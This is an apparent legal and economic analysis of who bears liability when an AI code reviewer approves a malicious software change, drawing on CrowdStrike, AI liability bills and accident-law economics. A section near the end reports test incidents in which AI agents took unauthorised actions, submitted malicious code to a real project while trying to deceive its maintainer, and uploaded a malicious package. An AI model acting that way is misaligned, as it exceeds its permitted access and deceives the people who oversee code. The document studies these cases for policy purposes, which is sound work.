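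On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, of a state court in Atlanta, let part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike continue. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) reported that the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived, and that Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. CRN also reported that the judge dismissed the fraud claim, but according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), a narrower fraud claim about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" survived. The reports probably differ because she rejected fraud claims about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022 and kept the rest.

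Ellerbe was unsympathetic to Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She said two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid the rule if they had wanted to (quoted in Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, 2025). In Georgia, however, a company can still sue in tort over a duty independent of the contract, and the state's computer trespass statute may create such a duty.

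The ruling did not establish that CrowdStrike did anything wrong, because at this stage a Georgia judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and dismisses a claim only if no provable facts could support it. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the parties were still exchanging evidence, and no later ruling has decided who was at fault.

Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, have fared worse. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims about airline services. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. That reasoning depends on airline law, so it would not bar claims by an invoicing firm's customers.

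Delta's contract with CrowdStrike contains a term that would fit a malicious change better than a programming error. CrowdStrike promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to keep out viruses, back doors and other routines "designed to" damage data or give outsiders access. CrowdStrike can argue that nobody designed its update to crash computers. A deploying firm that made the same promise and then shipped an attacker's code could not make that argument, and would have to prove that its review process was a reasonable effort.

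### Gross negligence and the liability cap

The contract between Delta and CrowdStrike limits liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said any damages would be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

Gross negligence may defeat the cap. In Georgia, where the term means failing to take even slight care, courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that excuses it. Transportation Today took Ellerbe's ruling as a sign that the cap would hold, but the comments it quoted concern the economic loss rule and do not settle whether the cap covers gross negligence.

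Delta's best evidence is that the missing precaution would have taken little effort. It alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by trying the update on a single computer. A firm with an AI reviewer could run an equally simple test by submitting one harmless change that imitates credential theft. A firm that gave the reviewer sole authority over production workflows without ever running such a test would be open to a similar accusation. So would a vendor that replaced the underlying model for all its customers on the same day. In its own report after the crash, which Delta quotes, CrowdStrike recommended releasing updates in stages, such as to 1% of machines and then 10%.

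Public apologies can hurt the company that makes them. Ellerbe cited the admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness, but they admit a company's own statements. In a case against Todoist, the claimant probably couldn't prove fault by citing the check for data theft that the company later added, but could use its chief executive's remark that the reviewer "didn't have enough guardrails".

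Other states treat liability caps differently. In 1992 New York's highest court considered the contract of a fire-alarm company whose dispatcher had ignored signals from a burning skyscraper. It held that gross negligence, which it defined as conduct that "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing, would defeat the contract's liability limit. In California, whose law governs many AI vendors' contracts, the Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. It has also refused to enforce releases for gross negligence in recreational settings, though it is less clear how this applies to a cap between two companies. In any of these states, a vendor whose reasonably tested reviewer missed an attack would probably keep its cap.

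### Whether an AI reviewer is a product

Under strict product liability, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness. American courts traditionally applied it to physical goods and have been reluctant to apply it to services or to the ideas in books, and software has features of all three.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let a claim against Google continue, on the theory that Google had supplied a component and helped build it into the app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling.

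The judge's distinction between design and expression resembles one from social media litigation. In 2023 a federal judge in California declined to classify entire platforms as products or services and examined each feature separately. Under that approach, an AI reviewer's comment looks like expression because it is an opinion that a developer can ignore. An approval that satisfies a merge rule looks more like a mechanism because it removes a block on merging, whether or not anyone reads the approval. The claimant would therefore want to challenge the approval feature rather than the wording of the review.

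The *Garcia* ruling also suggests when a model provider might be liable. A component maker is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. A provider that only sells access to its model is much less involved in integration than one whose engineers helped the vendor design the reviewer.

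Winning this argument would do little for the wholesaler, because the economic loss rule also applies to strict liability. It would help the injured patient. It might also help a family whose photos were deleted by a malicious update, if a court accepted that the photos were property. A design claim may also require evidence that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes it similar to a negligence claim.

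### When the vendor acts as its customer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening software and was rejected for every one. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because, as Mobley alleged, the employers had delegated to its software their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge distinguished this from a spreadsheet that sorts candidates as the employer instructs. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

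An AI reviewer that can approve changes has similarly taken over part of an engineer's job, while one that only comments is closer to the spreadsheet. But *Mobley* depends on discrimination laws that define an employer to include its agents. No comparable statute makes a software firm's agents liable to its customers for bad code review.

General agency law could still affect the claim. If the vendor were the deploying firm's agent, the firm might be responsible to others for the vendor's carelessness, and the vendor would owe the firm a duty of care. Vendors often deny this relationship in their contracts, but a court can look at how the companies actually worked together. The software itself cannot be a legal agent, because an agent must be a person or an organisation.

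### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore applies to the model provider, the tool vendor and the deploying firm.

The law doesn't create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. The wholesaler still has to prove every element of negligence, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The deploying firm can argue that a human would have missed the change too. The vendor and the model provider can each blame the way their customer set up the review.

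Lawyers will probably rephrase the forbidden defence that the model acted on its own as a claim that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Courts will have to decide when this is a real argument about foreseeability and when it only restates the forbidden defence. Records of testing would help courts decide, because a company that never tested its reviewer would struggle to argue that a failure was unforeseeable.

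### Data-breach class actions

After a leak, users often sue in a class action, in which a few people represent everyone affected. In *Delta hit by cyberattack; lawsuits claim passport info exposed*, Manins (2026) reported that Delta's customers had sued in federal court in Atlanta over about 433,000 exposed records. The customers blame weak security, and Delta says the claims are without merit.

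Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered concrete harm. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case against a credit bureau that had wrongly marked people as possible terrorists. The 1,853 class members whose misleading reports the bureau had sent to businesses could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts about them had stayed in the bureau's files.

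Courts differ on whether data theft alone counts as concrete harm. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Georgia held that customers had suffered concrete harm when thieves put their card details up for sale on the dark web. Users who can show fraud or a sale therefore have a stronger case than those who know only that an attacker copied their email addresses. State courts can apply looser rules, so some claimants sue there instead.

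California lets some victims of data theft claim damages without proving financial loss. If a company's failure to maintain reasonable security leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, each affected Californian can claim between $107 and $799, or their actual loss if it is higher. This data includes an email address with a password that opens the account. If the invoicing firm leaked such details of 50,000 Californians, it could owe between $5.35 million and $39.95 million. Claimants must first give the company 30 days to cure the violation. A company that had scrambled its passwords would also argue that the thief took nothing covered by the law, though that argument is weaker if it used an old scrambling method such as SHA-1, as Todoist had.

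These suits mainly target the company that held the data. The users have no relationship with the tool vendor, and to win a claim against it they would have to overcome the same problems of duty and causation as the wholesaler.

### Misleading claims about security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a private claimant. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. A deploying firm risks a deception case if it tells customers that a person checks every change but lets its AI reviewer approve some alone, even if no attack succeeds. Poor security can also be an unfair practice if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

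In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-based scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. A vendor that had no tests to support its advertising that an AI reviewer catches malicious code could face a similar complaint.

The FTC is less useful for compensating victims. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it cannot use its usual route to federal court to obtain refunds, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can impose an order requiring better security and outside audits, often for 20 years, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. The wholesaler cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have consumer protection laws that allow private claims, and some of these laws let businesses sue.

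### When an AI agent wrote the malicious change

Plaintiffs bring all these claims against parties other than the attacker because the attacker usually can't be found or can't pay. But if the malicious change came from an AI agent run by a solvent company, plaintiffs could seek damages from that company.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and tried to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

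AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and allowed internet access, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI is also unsure how far the agent treated the events as fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, as if this were part of a simulation.

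Suppose a private American company ran a test like AISI's, and an AI reviewer approved the agent's change to a library inside the invoicing software. The victims could sue the company, whereas they would find it hard to sue AISI in an American court because foreign governments have broad immunity. Claims that require intent, such as those under computer crime laws, would be hard to win if nobody at the company meant to attack anyone. A court would look at what the company's staff knew and intended, since software has no legal state of mind.

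Negligence fits better, and AISI's account shows what the evidence might look like. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the agents had not been told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. Each of these failures would have been fairly easy to avoid, and after these disclosures another company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable. In California, AB 316 would also stop that company from using the agent's autonomy as a defense.

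The company might argue that the AI reviewer's approval broke the chain of causation. This is unlikely to work, because a later person's ordinary failure to catch a danger doesn't usually excuse whoever created it. The deploying firm could no longer blame a human criminal. The economic loss rule would still protect both companies from the wholesaler's claim for lost income, but not from claims for injury or damaged property.

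A solvent defendant makes the most difference in states where each wrongdoer pays only its own share. In Georgia, a jury can assign part of the fault to a criminal who is not in court. Suppose a malicious change destroys $10 million of the wholesaler's data and a court treats this as property damage. If the jury puts 60% of the fault on an unknown attacker and 40% on the deploying firm, the wholesaler collects $4 million. If a solvent company ran the agent that wrote the change, the wholesaler can collect the other $6 million from that company. In California, where wrongdoers are jointly liable for financial damages, the wholesaler could claim the full $10 million from the deploying firm in either case. The deploying firm gains most there, because it can recover part of the money from the solvent company.

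If the same provider's model wrote the malicious change and powered the reviewer that approved it, a victim could allege two separate failures by that provider. The provider's liability caps bind its own customers, so they would not normally limit a claim by a victim who is not a customer.

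## Proposals to reform software liability

If the invoicing firm goes bankrupt after a malicious change, its American business customers will struggle to recover lost income from anyone else, because they have no contract with the company that sold the AI reviewer. Reformers have complained about such gaps for decades. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveys 123 articles on how to make vendors liable for insecure software.

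One complaint is that American courts routinely enforce vendors' disclaimers, even in standard contracts that the buyer couldn't negotiate, as Musser (2025) found in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods when they developed strict liability, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, but never did so for software.

Buyers also can't judge how secure a program is. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, compared this to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for good ones. An AI reviewer makes the problem worse for the wholesaler, which would have to judge both the invoicing software and a reviewer it has never heard of.

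### The 2023 strategy and the end of federal attestation

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law making software companies liable for insecure products. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* quotes its proposal to stop companies with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract". The strategy also proposed a safe harbour for companies that develop and maintain their software securely. The Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* quotes its position that responsibility should not fall on end users or on open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products.

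Congress never passed such a law. Even if it had, a ban on "fully" disclaiming liability might not have affected most AI vendors' contracts, because capping liability at one year's fees is not a full disclaimer.

The government had more success as a software buyer. Under rules stemming from a 2021 executive order, companies selling software to federal agencies had to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. A false statement could bring penalties or exclusion from federal contracts. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, legal scholar Jim Dempsey (2025) criticized the attestation form as too weak because it asked vendors to encrypt sensitive data only "to the extent practicable". He argued that vendors should instead attest that their software is free of specific flaws.

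The White House budget office withdrew the rules on 23 January 2026, criticising "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still use the form but no longer have to, and Morrison Foerster predicted more uncertainty for sellers in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). But Lipner, who runs the software industry's security non-profit SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome.

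The withdrawal matters to the liability debate because attestation was the main alternative to lawsuits. Lipner argued in 2024 that attestation, backed by occasional government audits and public descriptions of each vendor's process, would improve security more cheaply than courts could. That argument is harder to make now that attestation is no longer required.

Attestation might not have exposed careless use of AI approvals. The practices suppliers attested to came from the Secure Software Development Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Version 1.1 lets each organisation decide whether people, automated tools or both should examine its code, so a supplier that relied on an AI reviewer alone could probably have signed the attestation form truthfully.

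### One attack under three designs

Suppose the invoicing firm turns on AI approvals, a feature its vendor sells. An attacker with a stolen developer account submits a change that copies customers' records to an outside server. The AI reviewer approves it, no human reads it, and the firm releases it. The firm's business customers lose $15 million. Reformers have proposed three main ways of deciding who should pay.

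The narrowest proposals would make a vendor liable if its product contains a well-known flaw that the vendor could have avoided. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2019, proposed liability for attacks that exploit known flaws the vendor has not repaired. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposed a legal minimum based partly on a public list of common software weaknesses. For example, a product with a default password that nobody can change would not meet that minimum, however careful its maker had been.

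Lipner objected that few flaws are that easy to define, and that software could meet the minimum and still be very insecure. Dempsey replied in effect that vendors keep making the same mistakes. Of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses listed for 2024, 21 had been on the previous year's list, and techniques exist that eliminate some of them entirely. This is a good argument for having a minimum, but a minimum doesn't help with sabotage. The attacker in the example needs no default password and can write tidy code with none of the listed weaknesses.

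The reviewer might have a flaw of its own, but Musser doubts that deceiving an AI system counts as exploiting a vulnerability, because the attacker does not get past a formal security barrier. That doubt is weaker when the AI's approval allows a change to be merged, since the reviewer is then part of the barrier. Still, unless the list specifically covered AI reviewers, the customers would probably bear the $15 million.

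A broader proposal would impose a duty to develop software with reasonable care and let victims recover purely financial losses. The customers could sue the invoicing firm and would have a good case if no sensible firm would have let an AI alone approve changes to code that handles customer records. The firm could then sue the vendor if the vendor had never tested whether its reviewer could detect data theft.

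Musser favours a duty of care modelled on professional malpractice, under which only customers with a contract, or something close to one, could sue. The argument rests partly on the 2017 NotPetya attack, in which Russian-backed hackers hid malicious code in accounting software made by the Ukrainian company Linkos Group. Musser thinks Linkos almost certainly could not have prevented the attack, while CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update involved avoidable risks. Most American proposals would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike, because they cover only flaws that an attacker exploits. A duty of care would instead expose CrowdStrike and spare Linkos.

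The malpractice version would let the wholesaler sue the invoicing firm but not the vendor, because the wholesaler has no contract with the vendor. The reform would also have to restrict liability caps. Otherwise, the invoicing firm could still recover at most a year's fees from a careless vendor.

The third design is a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if they follow approved practices. In an article for Lawfare, Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky compared it to American copyright law, where online services escape liability for users' uploads if they follow set rules, and nearly all do. Dempsey would combine a safe harbour with the legal minimum and apply ordinary product liability principles to the cases in between. If both the invoicing firm and its vendor qualified for the safe harbour, the customers would get nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much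 a company has to do to qualify.

### What a safe harbour would have to require of AI approvals

A safe harbour that accepted NIST's framework as it stands would protect the invoicing firm too easily, because the framework lets the firm choose its own method of review. Detailed rules, on the other hand, go out of date, and rules for a particular AI model would do so within months. Lipner notes that a 2011 Microsoft security guide listed 32 errors that developers had to fix, all tied to a 2008 programming tool that Microsoft has long since replaced.

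A workable standard would therefore judge the reviewer by its results and restrict what it may approve. It would need separate conditions for the firm and the vendor, since neither controls everything:

| | Deploying firm | Tool vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A person approves changes to workflows, logins, payments and stored customer data | New customers start with those areas excluded |
| Testing | Tests the reviewer with its own instructions and settings | Tests every new model before it can approve anything |
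| Records | Keeps the history of merge settings and approvals | Keeps what the reviewer read and any warnings it discarded |
| Limiting damage | Restricts what any one change can reach | Lets customers suspend approvals immediately |

The testing condition should set a maximum miss rate, such as fewer than 5% of planted attacks. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 20, that is weak evidence that it meets this limit, because a reviewer that misses 14% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 5%. It would also have to approve harmless changes, because developers learn to ignore a tool that is usually wrong. According to Lipner, this becomes a danger when the false-alarm rate exceeds 50%.

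Even a score of 59 out of 59 would overstate the protection, because a real attacker can keep looking for a change that the reviewer misses. The limits on scope and damage therefore matter more than the score.

Somebody would also have to check compliance. Lipner warns that few people can judge a company's development process, and most of them would rather build one than inspect one. Without certification, every breach could lead to a lawsuit over whether the company qualified. The shortage of inspectors is a serious objection to certifying whole companies, but testing an AI reviewer on a set of secret changes is much less work.

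Under these conditions, the invoicing firm would lose its protection because it relied on the AI alone to approve a change to code that handles customer records. The vendor would keep its protection if it had met its own conditions. The customers could then recover damages from the firm if the law allowed claims for financial loss.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would put much more of the cost on the vendor. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would create a right to sue in federal court over harm from an AI system. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle.

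A "developer" under the bill is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so the model provider and the tool vendor would both qualify. They would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous. For defective design, the claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. One possible alternative is a reviewer that can't approve changes to sensitive code unless the customer overrides a warning.

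A "deployer", such as the invoicing firm, would be liable as if it were the developer only if it intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Turning on a feature that the vendor sells does neither. If the vendor was in the lawsuit and could pay, the court would have to dismiss the firm on request. The vendor might argue that relying on the AI alone was misuse, because its documentation advised adding a human review. That argument is weak because the feature's purpose is to satisfy the approval rule.

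If the vendor were insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the invoicing firm could be liable in its place. The firm could then seek reimbursement from the vendor, though that right would be worth little if the vendor were insolvent.

The bill's wording could upset this division. It defines an AI system broadly enough to include ordinary software that uses "computational methods" to facilitate decisions, which may describe the invoicing program. If so, the firm would be the developer of a product used to steal its customers' data. The bill is also unclear about which victims could sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on lawsuits lists only government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, the bill gives the wholesaler no claim because it is a company.

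The bill would bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability under the bill or state law. Judges would have to decide case by case whether capping liability at one year's fees is unreasonable, much as English courts do under the Unfair Contract Terms Act.

The bill contains no safe harbour, so complying with safety regulations would count as evidence for the developer but would not guarantee a win. The bill would also cover lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm occurred earlier, which raises questions of fairness, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

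PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which is very unlikely. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

### The bills of autumn 2026 and the elections

Hawley has since turned to AI agents that break into computer systems. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described a hearing on 30 September at which Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of the Republican Party. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill making operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The bill probably wouldn't help the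 invoicing firm's customers, because the reviewer didn't hack anyone. It could help if an AI agent had written the malicious change.

The CLAIM Act, a draft from the House Democrat Lori Trahan, is more relevant to the wholesaler's problem. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It concerns harm by the developers' agents, so the wholesaler would have to show that an AI code reviewer is such an agent.

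Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a duty of care for AI companies. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty enforced only by the government would not compensate anyone. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could remove California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy without giving victims anything in return.

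Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots, so any new rule on code review would most likely be part of a general liability law.

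### Europe's abandoned directive and the British review

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the product liability rules that start to apply this month. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The directive would still have required claimants to prove fault but made other parts of a claim easier. A court could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, such as a code reviewer's missing warning. But code reviewers were unlikely to count as "high-risk" AI, so the customers would have had no special right to evidence. To use the presumption, they would also have had to show that proving causation was excessively difficult. The recitals excluded cases in which a person acted on an AI's advice, so the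 directive probably would not have covered a comment from an AI reviewer, though it might have covered an approval that satisfied a merge rule.

Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the new product liability rules already help claimants with proof, and that companies did not need more regulation. Axel Voss, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, warned that victims would face 27 different national systems. His warning holds for companies and for financial losses, which the product liability rules leave out. But the withdrawn directive would have let national law decide which losses count, so the wholesaler would have gained little in countries that rarely compensate purely financial loss. A 2024 study for the Parliament by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker recommended a broader law covering software generally, which could have helped claimants more.

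The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability in 2025 and planned to hold a public consultation in the second half of 2026. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether downloaded software counts. Adding software to the definition would help people injured by a sabotaged device, but it would help victims of data theft only if the reform also added new kinds of loss, because the Act covers only injury and damage to private property.

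### Cost, open source and small firms

Lawsuits could ruin software vendors, though they rarely ruin other professionals. *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) explains that every customer receives the same code, so one mistake can harm all of them at once. If one vendor fails, few may be left, since four companies hold more than half of the market for software that protects individual computers. AI reviewers share this risk, because a weakness in one popular model could affect thousands of firms in the same week.

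The Solarium Commission proposed to cap damages at 15% of the vendor's annual revenue. Musser found that if the cap applied to each claimant separately, 425 large customers could together claim 6,375% of annual revenue, and if it applied to all claimants together, the first to win in court might take the full amount. Musser suggests letting the vendor combine the claims into a single class action that divides a limited fund among all the victims. The victims would still not be fully compensated, but the vendor would survive and a small customer would not lose its share to one that won in court sooner.

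Liability also costs vendors money when they have done nothing wrong. Lipner expects an "avalanche" of lawsuits that would divert budgets from security to lawyers, and a researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *Software liability* fears that people would exploit a new regime for financial gain. Those costs are real, but customers already bear costs under the current law. Dempsey rejects the claim that liability would stifle innovation, arguing that some vendors now have too little reason to adopt safer programming languages and techniques.

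Open-source developers have a stronger objection to liability, since they earn nothing from a library that may end up in thousands of products. The 2023 strategy would have shielded them, and so would Musser's rule that only contract partners can sue. The AI LEAD Act has no such exemption, so a volunteer who published a free AI reviewer could be strictly liable to strangers. Congress could fix this by copying the EU's exclusion for software supplied outside a commercial activity.

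The fixed cost of certification would hurt small firms most. A $50,000 audit would take 10% of annual revenue from a vendor that earns $500,000, but only 0.01% from one that earns $500 million. Since September 2025, Texas has shielded firms with fewer than 250 staff from punitive damages after a data breach if they maintained a suitable security programme. The requirements increase with firm size, and the smallest firms need little more than password rules and staff training. Victims can still claim their actual losses, so a similar rule for AI approvals would protect a small firm from punitive damages while still letting its customers claim their $15 million.

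## How the allocation of loss changes what each party does

A company has less reason to prevent malicious changes if it expects someone else to pay for the resulting losses, even when prevention would cost very little. Liability rules and contractual caps on liability therefore affect how many attacks succeed, as well as who bears the losses.

### Placing the loss where prevention is cheap

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and their prevention. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he also counted the costs of spreading risk and running the legal system, and that he wanted to put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the accident at the lowest cost.

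Economists later turned this idea into mathematics. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, models a company that spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A company that must pay for all the harm minimises the same sum, so it chooses that level out of self-interest. If it bears only a share s of the harm, it minimises x + s × p(x)h and takes too little care.

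For a single precaution, this gives Judge Learned Hand's test with one addition, the company's share of the loss. A company that cares only about money takes the precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in expected loss × share of the loss the company bears

In Shavell's simplest case, strict liability and negligence lead a company to take the same care, provided the court sets the right standard for negligence. Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident, so it takes every precaution worth its cost. Under negligence, it pays only when its care falls below the court's standard, so it meets that standard.

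### Human review at the deploying firm

All the figures in this example are assumptions. The invoicing firm faces a 2% chance each year that an attacker submits a malicious change. Its AI reviewer misses half of such changes, so the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1%. If engineers also read the sensitive changes, they would catch 60% of the malicious ones the AI missed, lowering the chance to 0.4%. A successful attack costs $30 million in total. Human review therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.6% of $30 million, or $180,000 a year.

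The firm's AI reads 54,000 changes a year, the volume Prasad reported for Todoist, and 5% of them (2,700) touch sensitive code. If an engineer needs half an hour to review each of these, at $100 an hour, human review costs $135,000 a year. The review is worth doing because it prevents $180,000 in losses, $45,000 more than it costs. But the firm will pay for it only if it bears more than 75% of those losses, because otherwise its own savings won't exceed the $135,000 cost.

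The vendor's liability cap barely affects the firm's decision about human review, because even a full payout of $108,000 would cover a tiny part of the loss. The firm's contracts with its own customers matter much more. Half of the $30 million loss in the earlier breakdown is compensation to business customers. If those customers have to bear their own losses, because of the firm's sales terms or the economic loss rule, the firm bears only $15 million. Human review is then worth only $90,000 to the firm, so the firm skips it.

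The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If engineers caught only 30% of the AI's misses, human review would save $90,000, and no party would pay $135,000 for it. If the yearly chance of an attack were 4%, human review would save $360,000, and a firm bearing 40% of the loss would pay for it.

The firm could also check fewer changes. Suppose the riskiest 900 of the 2,700, such as those to workflows and login code, account for 80% of the risk. Checking only those costs $45,000 and prevents $144,000 in losses, so a firm bearing a third of the loss would do it. Checking the other 1,800 costs $90,000 and prevents only $36,000 in losses, so it isn't worth doing, whoever bears the loss. On these figures, a liability rule would be too strict if it made firms review every change and too lax if it let them review none.

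### A better reviewer from the vendor

Now suppose that the vendor has 1,000 customers like the invoicing firm, none of which uses human review, and that it could spend $1 million a year on an improvement that catches 40% of the malicious changes its reviewer now misses.

Without the improvement, about ten customers a year suffer a successful attack and lose a total of $300 million. The improvement costs $1 million and prevents four of those attacks, which saves customers $120 million, or 120 times its cost. But the vendor pays each victim at most $108,000, so preventing four attacks reduces its payouts by at most $432,000, and it would not spend the $1 million on the basis of liability alone. The reduction would probably be even smaller, because the vendor is unlikely to pay the full cap every time under "as is" terms.

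A small increase in the cap would be enough to change the vendor's decision. At $250,000 per customer, a little over two years' fees, the improvement would save the vendor $1 million, which is as much as it costs. If the same reduction cost $50 million a year, it would still be worth making, but the vendor would make it only if the cap were at least $12.5 million per customer. Moderate caps can therefore be enough to bring about cheap improvements, but expensive ones need much more liability or some other incentive.

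The model provider's position is similar but more extreme. If 20 such vendors used its model and it made the same improvement in the model itself, their customers would save $2.4 billion a year. But the vendors' own payouts would fall by only $8.64 million, so the improvement would reduce the claims they could bring against the provider by at most that amount.

### Whether reputation fills the gap

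Vendors also want to keep their customers. In the example, the vendor needs another $568,000 a year to make the $1 million improvement worthwhile. Six extra customers would bring in $648,000 in fees, before the cost of serving them. Each existing customer should be willing to pay up to $120,000 a year more for the improvement, which is more than its current bill. If customers knew all this, competition would give the vendor the same incentive to make the improvement that liability would.

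In Shavell's analysis, if customers can see the risk of each company's product, companies take the right care without any liability, because buyers compare the price plus the risk. If customers know only the average risk across the market, a company that takes more care can't charge more for it, so it has no reason to. If customers underestimate the risk, they may also turn down a better warranty, because it raises the price and seems to offer little in return. For example, a software firm that doesn't expect to be sabotaged won't pay extra for a $5 million liability cap.

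Buyers of AI reviewers are closer to the second and third cases than to the first. On the assumed figures, a customer that relies on the reviewer alone suffers a successful attack about once a century, so it can learn almost nothing from its own experience. Even the vendor could see ten failures one year and six the next by chance. Published catch rates also help little because they mostly cover ordinary bugs.

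Reputation is a stronger incentive for the deploying firm than for the vendor or model provider, because the firm's name is on the product. The $11 million of lost subscriptions in the earlier breakdown is a reputational loss, which the firm bears however the law assigns liability. After Todoist's breach, the headlines named Todoist, not the companies whose models its reviewer used. Customers can punish a vendor or model provider only if they find out which one was involved.

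### When both sides must take care

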